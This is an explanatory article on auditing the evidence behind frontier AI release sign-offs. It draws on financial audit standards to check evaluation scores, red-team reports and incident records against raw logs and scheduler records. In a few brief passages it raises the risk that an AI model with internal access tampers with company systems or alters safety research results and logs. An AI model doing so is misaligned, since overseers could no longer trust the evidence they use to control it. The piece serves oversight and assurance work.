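# How auditors test the information behind an AI safety sign-off

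## What a safety reviewer sees before approving a release

A release sign-off is the recorded decision by an authorised person or committee that an AI model may go into use. The use may be public, such as in a company's chatbot, or internal, such as when the company's own engineers write code with the model. Frontier companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, make this decision under safety policies they wrote themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published such a policy after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and note that new legislation increasingly relies on these policies to hold the companies to account.

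The reviewer who signs off on a release has rarely run the tests. They rely on a file containing summaries of test results, findings from people who tried to break the model, incident data, and colleagues' arguments based on this evidence. If the file is wrong, even a reviewer with good judgment can approve a release that should have been rejected, just as a reviewer with poor judgment can when the file is accurate.

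### Who signs, and at what point

At OpenAI, several bodies share the decision. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the framework's original text, which dates largely from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. The advisory group and the board committee still have a role in the process described in OpenAI's newer *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

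An OpenAI model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. During research the model stays in a sealed environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI tests its behaviour first. Some of these tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay recorded sessions from Codex, the company's programming assistant, to measure how the model tends to act. Before public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and automated attacks, and outside parties test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use, so the file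 for a public release should include a record of the model at work, which the earlier file could not.

OpenAI would like this paperwork to develop into safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, defines them as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The company treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match. Unlike a stack of test results, a safety case has a conclusion, and a reader can see which evidence supports each step towards it. The signer can then find the weak steps in the argument, provided the evidence is what its authors think it is.

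Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process", which takes place before the company's own staff start using a model. The section is in the chapter on misalignment, broadly the danger that a model acts in ways its makers would reject. The reason for a separate internal review is clear from the fifth of the chapter's eight numbered claims, where Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from outside use to be unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described how a model with wide access to an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

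When a company uses a model internally but does not plan to release it, the internal sign-off is the only one. Anthropic's staff "heavily used" one such model, Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2 and had not put it through the full set of predeployment tests. More models may end up in the same position, since Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on 30 November.

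### From raw record to sign-off file

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model under fixed conditions, with a rule for scoring the answers. The model attempts each task, often many times, and each attempt produces a transcript and a score. Testers run the evaluation on a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training may continue after the checkpoint is saved, so the version tested may differ from the version released.

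Software turns the scores into a rate, and staff compare it with a level they fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, shows that this step involves much judgement. OpenAI sorts most dangers into three tiers. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The evaluations measure only proxies for such abilities. Some can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so staff add expert red-teaming, consultations and outside tests. They then condense the test results and discussions into a single tier, which reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

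That finding can change after further testing. OpenAI first assessed that its Astra model might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model did. OpenAI also uses "structured scorecards" to assess categories of risk at various stages, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Scorecards are useful for comparing risks but leave little room to explain why two testers disagreed about a score.

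Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards, in order to find weaknesses. Its raw records are messier than an evaluation's, and include long conversations, abandoned lines of attack and notes on tricks that partly worked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mentions hundreds of participants in a programme that pays outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, and by October 2026 the company had also built an automated red-teaming system. No committee can read all the material this produces. A summary might give the number of attacks that worked, how serious each was and which ones engineers have since blocked, but somebody has to decide what counts as "worked" and as "serious".

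An incident record is a company's account of a model or safeguard failure, from the first ticket to the closing note. Under its framework, OpenAI may learn of an event from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press or a review of activity on its platform. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and response teams look for its root cause, scope and impact. An event can drop out of the process at any of these points, and the signer will then probably see neither the event nor the decision to set it aside.

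One of Anthropic's own investigations shows how sharply a record can be reduced before a reviewer sees it. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web reports that those platforms carried about 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every human message, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, 92 in all, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is a sensible way to search a record of that size, but the conclusion depends on how accurate the flagging was, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot judge that.

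At the end of the process, OpenAI documents why the remaining risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. The person writing it may be working from summaries of other summaries rather than from the logs.

### Four questions to ask of the file

Safety reviewers inevitably see a condensed version of the evidence, and most of the omitted material should be left out. But a bad summary can look the same as a good one. A good summary is complete, containing everything it should. It is accurate, so its statements match the underlying records. It is current, describing the model and the facts as they stand on the day of the decision. It is also unfiltered, meaning that no one removed or softened findings, caveats or severity ratings as the information passed upwards.

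A file can fail any one of these and pass the other three, as these invented cases show.

| Question | A file that fails only this question |
|---|---|
| Is it complete? | The results of one biology evaluation stayed on a contractor's server because nobody asked for them, while everything that did arrive is correct, recent and in the testers' own words. |
| Is it accurate? | A typing slip has turned 89 refusals per 100 dangerous requests into 98, in a file that covers every test of the release version and keeps every warning. |
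| Is it current? | Every result is there, correct and candidly worded, but the results belong to a checkpoint from three weeks ago and the company is about to release a later one. |
| Is it unfiltered? | All the tests, figures and incidents appear, correct and up to date, but the testers' "we would not rely on this result" has become "some uncertainty remains". |

The questions partly overlap, because a manager who deletes a finding leaves the file both filtered and incomplete. They are still worth asking separately because the problems have different causes. Results can be left on a server without anyone meaning to hide them, whereas a caveat is usually weakened because somebody reworded it. These cases are realistic. For example, Anthropic has acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report did not consider the contractor platforms.

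How current a document is depends partly on its evidence cutoff, the date after which its authors stopped adding new information. Anthropic (2025) disclosed that its pilot risk report relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, when it sent the main draft out for review. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. A month's lag is a bigger problem for a release decision than for a periodic report, and a similar gap opens whenever testers finish before the day the committee meets.

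### Why a careful reviewer can still get it wrong

To auditors, a control is any safeguard an organisation sets up to prevent an error or catch it in time, such as a password or a second signature on a payment. In a management review control, such as a release sign-off, a responsible person examines information and acts on what looks wrong. The sign-off works only if the information shows the problem and the reviewer can notice it.

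A competent reviewer will notice a total that does not add up, a conclusion stronger than its evidence supports, or the absence of a test she knows the team always runs. She will not notice that a plausible figure of 98 should be 89, or that an incident was never logged. Rereading the file does not reveal either problem and may make her overconfident.

A hypothetical example shows how much lost findings can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and testers catch 90 of them without raising any false alarms. If every finding reaches the reviewer's file, 910 models have a clean file and 10 of those are flawed, about 1.1 per cent. If three in ten findings are lost before they reach the file, another 27 flawed models look clean, which makes 37 out of 937, or 3.9 per cent. A model with a clean file is then more than three times as likely to be seriously flawed, even though the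 tests and the reviewer are as good as before.

The file a safety reviewer sees can omit a problem because nobody has detected it yet. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company has said that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. Even scrupulous people preparing a file in May could have left it out. Auditing standards for company accounts address this kind of dependence on available information by not letting an auditor rely on a manager's review without testing the information the manager used.

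### Who might check the file

The safety team knows the material best, but it also ran many of the tests and wrote much of the file, so it would be checking its own work. A second group inside the company can help. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team saw the redacted passages of the April 2026 report, and its job, like that of the outside reviewers, was to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Such criticism of a document is useful, but it is narrower than an internal audit.

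Internal audit gives independent assurance about an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. By design, it has unrestricted access to internal information. A company may hire outsiders to do some or all of the work, because internal audit is defined by whom the auditors report to and what they examine. They may examine a model's dangerous capabilities and the process for approving releases, including whether the people who approved a model saw the information they should have seen.

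Outside evaluators mostly test models and safeguards, or criticise a company's arguments about risk. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that they have expertise in assessing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. How much they see varies a good deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Under a newer arrangement, Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access like that of an employee.

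At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any kind of assurance covered company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Outside assessors have since gained more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who will work on site. Their stated subjects are model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so it is unclear whether anyone will trace a finding from the test log to the page that the signer reads.

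## The audit rules for information a company produces about itself

Financial auditors depend on the companies they audit for most of their evidence. A company's finance staff prepare both the accounts and the lists, schedules and system reports that support them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Its main rule on information that companies produce about themselves is paragraph .10 of *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence.

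### Accurate, complete and detailed enough

Under paragraph .10, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. She must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for her purpose.

Suppose a finance manager gives an auditor a list of unpaid customer invoices. The auditor can compare the list with the underlying invoices and delivery records, or she can examine the system that generates it to find out who can alter the list and whether it includes every unpaid invoice. An auditor with an AI company's evaluation summary would have the same choice. She could compare the summary with the test logs, or examine the software and approvals used to produce summaries from the logs.

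The requirement about detail is easy to overlook, but without enough detail a correct figure can mislead. A summary might correctly report that a model refused 98 per cent of 1,000 dangerous requests, when it refused all 900 that were fairly mild but answered 20 of the 100 that concerned biological weapons. A reviewer deciding about biological risk needs to know about those 20, and rechecking the 98 per cent figure will not reveal them.

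### Which evidence deserves more trust

The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original document rather than a copy or a scan. Information from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over that information, including controls over the company's computer systems.

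A sign-off file usually ranks low on this scale, because company staff condense it from other documents and pass it upwards. An auditor could get better evidence inside the company, for example by downloading a test log from the evaluation server herself instead of accepting the same log as an email attachment. The ranking is only rough, though. An outside tester who had two days with a model may know less about it than the employee who spent months on it. An auditor also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, since five summaries that staff wrote from one faulty log all share its fault.

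Asking people questions, which auditors call inquiry, is useful but never enough by itself to show that a control works. If an auditor asks the head of evaluations whether every result is in the file and writes down "yes", she has learned what the head of evaluations believes, and perhaps where to look next, but she has not tested whether the file is complete.

Sometimes the evidence conflicts. An incident summary might list four events while an engineer mentions a fifth. Under paragraph .29, the auditor has to do whatever work will resolve the conflict, such as reading the original tickets, and then consider what else it affects. If the incident count is wrong, the risk assessment that relied on it may be wrong too.

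The rule also covers experts the company employs or hires. An auditor who relies on one must evaluate the specialist's data, significant assumptions and methods, and must test the accuracy and completeness of any data the company supplied. The auditor also looks at whether the company can influence the specialist's judgement, for example as an employer or a client, and seeks stronger evidence if it can. Suppose a developer hires a biologist to judge how much a model would help someone make a weapon. If staff send her only 40 of the 60 relevant transcripts, her conclusion covers only those 40, even if her reasoning is excellent. An auditor who checked only her qualifications and argument would not discover the missing transcripts.

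### Outside reports that arrive through the company

Independent evidence loses some of its value if the company handles it before it reaches the auditor. Paragraph .10A, a recent addition to AS 1105, covers this case. It applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so auditors are using it for the first time on companies' 2026 accounts.

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) explains that a company stores outside information in its own systems, often processes it, and could modify it before giving it to the auditor. The auditor must therefore find out where the information came from and what the company did with it before handing it over. She must then either test the information for changes and evaluate their effect, or test the controls over how the company receives, keeps and processes it.

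An auditor can check whether a company has changed information from an outside source by comparing the company's version with what it originally received, or with a version she gets directly from the source. For example, the PCAOB says an auditor can compare interest rates with the US Treasury's own figures. Some changes are harmless, such as rewriting European dates in the American format. But deleting entries or wrongly altering a customer's details, an amount or a quantity can make the information unreliable, even if done by accident.

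The parallel in AI safety is a red-team report that an outside firm writes and the developer forwards to the release committee. The committee may receive an earlier draft, or a version without the appendix that holds the worst transcripts. Redactions are also modifications, and the auditor would have to decide whether they matter. If staff summarise the report instead of forwarding it, the summary is the company's own information and paragraph .10 fits better. A commenter on the PCAOB's draft made a similar point about outside data that a company processes until it is no longer really external.

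In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the PCAOB promised not to fault auditors for skipping the separate test if they first conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. In one case from the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), a company receives PDF invoices from many small suppliers and stores them unchanged, and its auditor needs no separate test. In another, a company converts its bank's daily payment feed into a different format for its own system. Its auditor does need a separate test, and can compare a selection of payments with the bank statements.

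A red-team report is more like the payment feed than the invoices. There are few such reports, each may weigh heavily in the decision, and the developer has an interest in what they contain, so it would be hard to call the risk remote. The simplest test is to ask the red team for its own copy, if the contract allows it. When a contract limits what outsiders may disclose, the auditor has to consider how that affects their evidence. The publication veto that METR accepted from Anthropic is one such limit.

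### Testing what the reviewer saw

So far the auditor has been testing information that she wants to use. When she wants to know whether a manager's review works, she has a separate duty to test the information the manager used. People often confuse the two. Suppose an auditor takes refusal rates straight from an AI company's test logs and confirms that they are right. She now has good evidence about the model, but she still doesn't know whether the release committee's review works, because the committee may have seen different figures.

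In company accounts, this duty comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to report every year on whether their financial controls are effective and auditors of larger companies to attest to that report. Many of those controls are management reviews. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), known as Practice Alert 11, explains how to test these reviews. It is staff guidance on an existing standard and does not have the force of a rule. The staff wrote it after inspectors had repeatedly found auditors falling short.

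A signature showing that a review took place provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective, according to the alert. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did, and also test the controls over the reports and data the reviewer used.

The alert's worked example is a company with four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares expenses with the forecast and with the previous year, investigates differences above a set size, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. For selected months, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the comparison and checks whether she finds the same differences. She reads summaries of some of the meetings and inspects what the chief financial officer received. She also tests the controls over the company's central computer system, which the figures come from.

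An auditor could examine a release committee in much the same way. She would obtain the exact file its members had, identify the results they should have questioned, and check whether anyone did and what happened next. She would also examine how the file was produced. The alert mentions auditors who never tested the logic of the queries that extract data for a report. A similar fault in an evaluation system might be a query that selects only "completed" test runs and so omits every run that crashed, including those that crashed because the model did something unexpected.

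Some reviews are too coarse to catch the errors that matter, however diligent the reviewer is. The PCAOB staff call this a lack of precision. A review of revenue by product is normally more precise than one of total revenue, and a reviewer who investigates small differences will catch more errors than one who investigates only large ones. Precision also depends on knowing roughly what the figures should be. Comparing costs with a budget works well for rent and salaries, which are predictable, but may not for complicated accounts, where the company may need other controls as well. Release committees find it especially hard to know what results to expect, because the previous model's results are a poor guide to how a more capable one will perform. The committees probably need someone to check individual evaluations before the file reaches them.

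If an auditor tests a control months before the end of the year, she has to update her conclusion, and asking whether anything has changed is rarely enough for a high-risk control. An AI company might have a sound reporting process in March and then reorganise its evaluation team in June. It would be a mistake for an auditor to rely on her March tests for an August release without updating them.

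### Why one accurate file proves little

PCAOB staff warn that an auditor cannot infer that a control is effective merely because she found no misstatements. Auditors must test the control directly. An auditor might check a whole sign-off file against the logs and find no errors even though the company's reporting process is unreliable. There may have been no errors for the process to catch, or one employee may have corrected them by hand beforehand.

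A few clean files are weak evidence that the process works. If a process loses a serious finding from one file in five, independently each time, each file has an 80 per cent chance of being clean, and three in a row would be clean about half the time. An auditor would need 14 clean files in a row before the chance of that happening fell below 5 per cent. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, 14 files would take about four years, and the company would have changed its process more than once by then. The long wait between releases is therefore a reason to examine the process itself: who adds results to the file, what the software leaves out, and who can edit a severity rating. Under Practice Alert 11, auditors likewise test controls over infrequent events, such as a merger, where an error could be material.

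A reliable process also doesn't guarantee that a particular file is right, since a process that gets 19 files in 20 right can still get today's file wrong. A committee about to release a model therefore needs someone to test the file it has been given. If a board intends to rely on that committee for the next year, it needs someone to test the process.

### Internal auditors and access to the record

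The *Global Internal Audit Standards*, published by the profession's global association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (2024), apply to more than financial audits. When planning an audit, internal auditors must gather "reliable, relevant, and sufficient information" about the activity, its risks and its controls. This wording is broader than the PCAOB's test of accuracy and completeness, and leaves more to the auditor's judgement.

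The standards are stronger on access. They make the board and senior managers responsible for supporting internal audit's unrestricted access to records, people and property. The institute treats a manager's failure to provide requested information in good time as interference. If managers restrict access and will not resolve the matter, the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, must take it to the board. Managers can record their disagreement with a finding, but the auditors need not change it without a valid reason. This gives some protection against filtering, at least for the auditors' own findings.

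Unrestricted access is harder to grant when the records include model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues sort a frontier company's information into four types and consider what an auditor loses without each.

| Type of information | Examples | What an auditor cannot do without it | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Plan the audit properly or assess how the board oversees risk | Ordinary company systems |
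| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Judge whether the company designed its controls well | Ordinary systems, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Find out whether staff follow the procedures | Supervised access |
| Technical | Test results, logs, code, model weights | Test a model, or test technical controls thoroughly | A clean room, with limits on time and use |

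A clean room here is a sealed computing environment that logs everything auditors do and lets them inspect material but not copy it out. The paper also proposes giving auditors different levels of access, so that a generalist reads policies and minutes while a technical specialist works in the clean room. OpenAI set a precedent for limits on time and volume when it gave Apollo Research a restricted number of queries, over a fixed period, to study the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

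When even these arrangements are impossible, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to weaken their conclusion. Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, from limited assurance, which rests on less evidence. An auditor who had seen only policies and procedures should give limited assurance and explain why.

Most tests of a sign-off file may conflict with security less than they seem to. An auditor comparing a summary with the results behind it needs logs, transcripts and tickets, some of them sensitive, but seldom the model's weights. She can even confirm without the weights that the company released the version it tested, by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that engineers compute from each set of weights.

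### What currently binds an AI company

None of these financial rules applies to a safety review. If an AI company lists its shares in the United States, its auditor must test its revenue figures under AS 1105, but not its refusal rates. The internal audit standards extend to any activity in an organisation, so they could cover a release decision, but they do not require a company to have that decision audited.

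The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is also revising ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence in the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use. This is its second attempt. According to the IAASB (2025), the earlier draft drew a significant amount of feedback about technology, which the board is addressing in its current project. The IAASB (2026) published a new draft on 5 August 2026, with stronger requirements for evaluating the relevance and reliability of information, and is taking comments until 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. The board has written general principles rather than rules for particular technologies, which should make the standard easier to adapt to other kinds of record.

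The closest thing to an assurance rule for AI companies is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed. As Gomez and colleagues explain, Commitment 8 requires a signatory to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how it identifies, prioritises, mitigates and monitors systemic risk. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The company decides how to organise the work and whether insiders or outsiders do it. It could apparently meet the commitment with a sound review of its written procedures, without anyone checking sign-off files against the logs.

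### Where the comparison with accounts breaks down

Double entry is one reason accounts are easier to test than safety records. Bookkeepers record each transaction in at least two places, so if they leave out one half, the totals no longer match. Red-team conversations aren't recorded this way. Double entry doesn't reveal a transaction that nobody recorded at all, because the books still balance. Auditors find those through other records, such as bank statements and suppliers' letters. Safety work also leaves other records, such as logs of computing time and contractors' invoices. These weren't designed to balance, but an auditor can still use them to look for gaps in the safety records.

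A ledger also has a reasonably clear population, meaning the full set of items a report draws on, so an auditor can say what belongs in a year's sales. An AI company can count the tests it ran and the incidents it logged, but nobody can list all the attacks that might work on a model or the incidents that nobody noticed. This objection is stronger than the one about double entry. An auditor can check that a file is complete relative to the company's records, and can go somewhat further by looking for events the company should have logged, much as financial auditors search for unrecorded debts. But she cannot establish that the list of dangers is complete.

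Auditors must also judge materiality, meaning whether an error is large enough to matter. In a financial audit, they can set a sum of money and spend little time on errors well below it. A safety file has no comparable unit for measuring errors. One transcript in a million may be trivial, or it may show the model helping with a weapon. Internal auditors already work without a money threshold, because the Institute of Internal Auditors has them weigh the complexity, materiality or significance of risks. An AI company could adopt a similar test and call an error material if correcting it might change the release decision. This works less well at a company like OpenAI, where staff assign a risk tier through holistic judgement and nobody can calculate which error would have changed the result. It would be more practical to check every finding in the gravest categories and sample the rest. The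 PCAOB lets auditors examine a whole population when the risk is significant and other methods of selection would not give them enough evidence.

Anthropic has warned that a model might tamper with safety results, a risk with no real counterpart in bookkeeping. If one did, a summary could match the log exactly and both would be wrong. Before relying on the log, the auditor would have to ask which people or systems could write to it.

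The best reply to all these objections is that the basic rule requires only a report, the records used to prepare it, and a person who is about to rely on it. An AI company has all three, and the rule doesn't require a ledger or a sum of money. An auditor's conclusion would be narrower than an opinion on a set of accounts. She could establish that a sign-off file agrees with the company's records, and name the records she was unable to test. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, this check could identify the 27 flawed models whose findings never reached the reviewer, but not the 10 whose flaws the testers missed.

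## Testing evaluation summaries

An evaluation score should be the easiest item in a sign-off file to check, because software produces most of it and leaves records. An invented file, for example, contains the sentence "The model scored 14 per cent on the cyberattack evaluation, below the danger threshold of 18 per cent." The evaluation has 100 tasks, and in each one the model tries to break into a practice computer system. In one run, the model attempts all 100 tasks, and the run's score is the percentage it completes. The summary covers eight runs, so 14 per cent means 112 successes in 800 attempts.

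An auditor can start from a statement in an evaluation summary and work back to the records behind it. Auditors call this vouching, and it finds figures that are wrong or have no source. In tracing, the auditor starts from the records and checks that each one reached the summary, which finds omissions. Vouching alone isn't enough, since every figure in a summary can match its log even when someone has left other logs out.

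### From the sentence back to the model

The auditor should check the threshold in the sentence as carefully as the score. If someone chose 18 per cent after seeing a score of 14, the comparison means very little, so the auditor looks for a dated document showing that the threshold was set before the runs began. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, asks for limits to be set in advance for this reason, but acknowledges that its own worked example set none. Safety reports often lack similar criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on three leading models from spring 2025 and found that none gave concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions about the model's abilities.

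The sentence usually summarises a table of results, and someone may have copied the wrong row or put the right number under the wrong label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the report that accompanied those models, contained slips of this kind. Two days after publishing it, the company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. An average can also be correct and still hide a bad result, as with the 98 per cent refusal rate described earlier. In the worked example from *MERCI Cards*, the average was 0.92, but two of the individual qualities scored below 0.80.

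The script that turns the individual results into the table may drop unfinished runs. It may also count attempts that never took place as failures. If the practice system failed to start in 100 of the 800 attempts, the 112 successes came from only 700 real attempts, and the score should be 16 per cent.

Before the script can count successes, a scorer must decide which attempts succeeded. The scorer may be a human expert, another AI model or a program that looks for a planted password. Rigid scoring rules can make a capable model look weak, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark evaluations. For instance, a scorer might reject a correct answer because it uses different units.

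The format of the questions matters too. Reed and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that required the model to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI's figure was accurate, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI's report came out. But a reader who saw only that report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

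The run logs contain the transcripts and settings. The auditor has to check that the answers in them came from the right model, which is harder when a product can switch models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which outside evaluators found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through, and the switch appeared in a separate log event rather than in the response. An auditor who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it answered alone and on those where Opus 4.8 supplied some or all of the answer.

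The log should also name the checkpoint that produced the answers, so that the auditor can compare it with the version the company releases.

### Recalculating, regrading and rerunning

Recalculating the average takes so little work that the auditor can include every attempt. She takes the marks from the raw logs and uses her own short program, because rerunning the team's script would repeat any mistakes in it. This catches copying errors and faulty arithmetic, but not marks that were wrong to begin with.

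To test the marks, she or a specialist regrades a sample of transcripts without seeing the original marks. In a danger evaluation, she should spend most of her time on the supposed failures. If one in twenty of the 688 failures in the invented summary was really a success, the model has about 34 more successes and its score rises to just over 18 per cent, above the threshold. The number of transcripts she needs to read depends on how rare an error she wants to catch, and the same calculation applies to red-team findings.

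When an AI model does the grading, the developer should report under STREAM whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts or another automated grader. The standard includes a made-up example in which experts regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their marks have a correlation of about 0.8 with the model's. An auditor also needs to know how often the grader marks a real success as a failure. The coefficient in the example compares only rankings, so a grader that halved every mark would still appear to agree perfectly with the experts.

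In reperformance, the auditor runs the evaluation again with the same checkpoint and settings. She shouldn't expect an identical score, because model outputs are partly random. If the attempts are independent, the average of three new runs has a standard error of about 2 points. An average of 15 per cent would therefore support the reported 14, while an average of 21 would call for an explanation. She doesn't need a copy of the weights, since she can choose the settings and watch the evaluation staff start the runs. Long agentic tasks are expensive to repeat, so it makes sense to begin with the scores closest to a threshold.

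### Finding runs that nobody reported

None of these checks would reveal that the team ran the evaluation more than eight times. If the auditor asks the team for its logs, she may well receive only the eight in the summary. She needs a list of runs from a source the team does not control.

One such source is the compute scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to a company's chips. It typically records who started each job, when, on which machines and whether it finished. Bills for computing time are another record, and an outside testing firm's invoices may show work done elsewhere. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say auditors should be able to examine non-public information, including compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews.

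The auditor asks the infrastructure staff for every job that loaded a candidate checkpoint before the sign-off. Searching by checkpoint is safer than searching by job name, since the evaluation team probably chose the names. She then matches each job to a log and each log to a line in the summary. A run that crashes may resume as a second job, though, and one job may contain several runs. An evaluation that sends its questions to a model already running on a shared server may not have its own job, so she would also need the server's record of requests. She must be able to classify every run as reported, aborted, repeated or excluded, and find out why any run is missing from the summary.

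An engineer with enough access could also delete entries from the scheduler's list undetected, unless the company keeps tamper-evident logs. The list is still much better evidence than the team's own folder of results, because hiding a run would require changing records in more than one place.

In the invented example, the scheduler lists 12 runs. The four missing from the summary scored 26, 28, 30 and 32 per cent.

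| Runs | Number of runs | Successes | Attempts | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the summary | 8 | 112 | 800 | 14% |
| Missing from the summary | 4 | 116 | 400 | 29% |
| All runs on the scheduler | 12 | 228 | 1,200 | 19% |

The true mean is 19 per cent, which is above the threshold of 18, even though every figure in the summary matches its log.

The auditor can work out how much the missing runs matter before she recovers them. Reaching the 18 per cent threshold over 1,200 attempts would take 216 successes. The reported runs contain 112, so the four missing runs would have to contain 104, an average success rate of 26 per cent. If the logs no longer exist and that rate is plausible, she can't confirm that the model was below the threshold.

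### When a team may leave a run out

Teams often have good reasons to discard a run. It may have been a pilot meant to find faults in the software, or a practice system may have broken halfway through. An exclusion is legitimate if the team would have made it regardless of the score and also excluded every other run with the same fault.

Suppose the team explains that the four missing runs had internet access by mistake, and that the model looked up published solutions. This would be a good reason to leave them out, because the scores would reflect searching rather than hacking. The auditor can check the network settings for all 12 runs. If three of the reported runs also had internet access, the team applied its rule only when the score was high. The auditor can also read the transcripts to see whether the model found any solutions, and check whether the team noted the fault before or after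 it saw the scores. The strongest test is to repeat the four runs without internet access. If the team is right, the new scores should fall to around 14 per cent.

Now suppose that the four runs gave the model four times as long to work on each task. Extra time doesn't make a run faulty, but if the team fixed a standard time limit in advance, it can reasonably leave these runs out of the average. It should still report them elsewhere in the file, because they show what a patient attacker might achieve. STREAM asks developers to report results under major alternative conditions or to state that they ran no such tests. In one of its made-up examples, a model's score rises from 47.3 to 63.7 per cent when testers give it better supporting software and more resources, and keep the best of five attempts.

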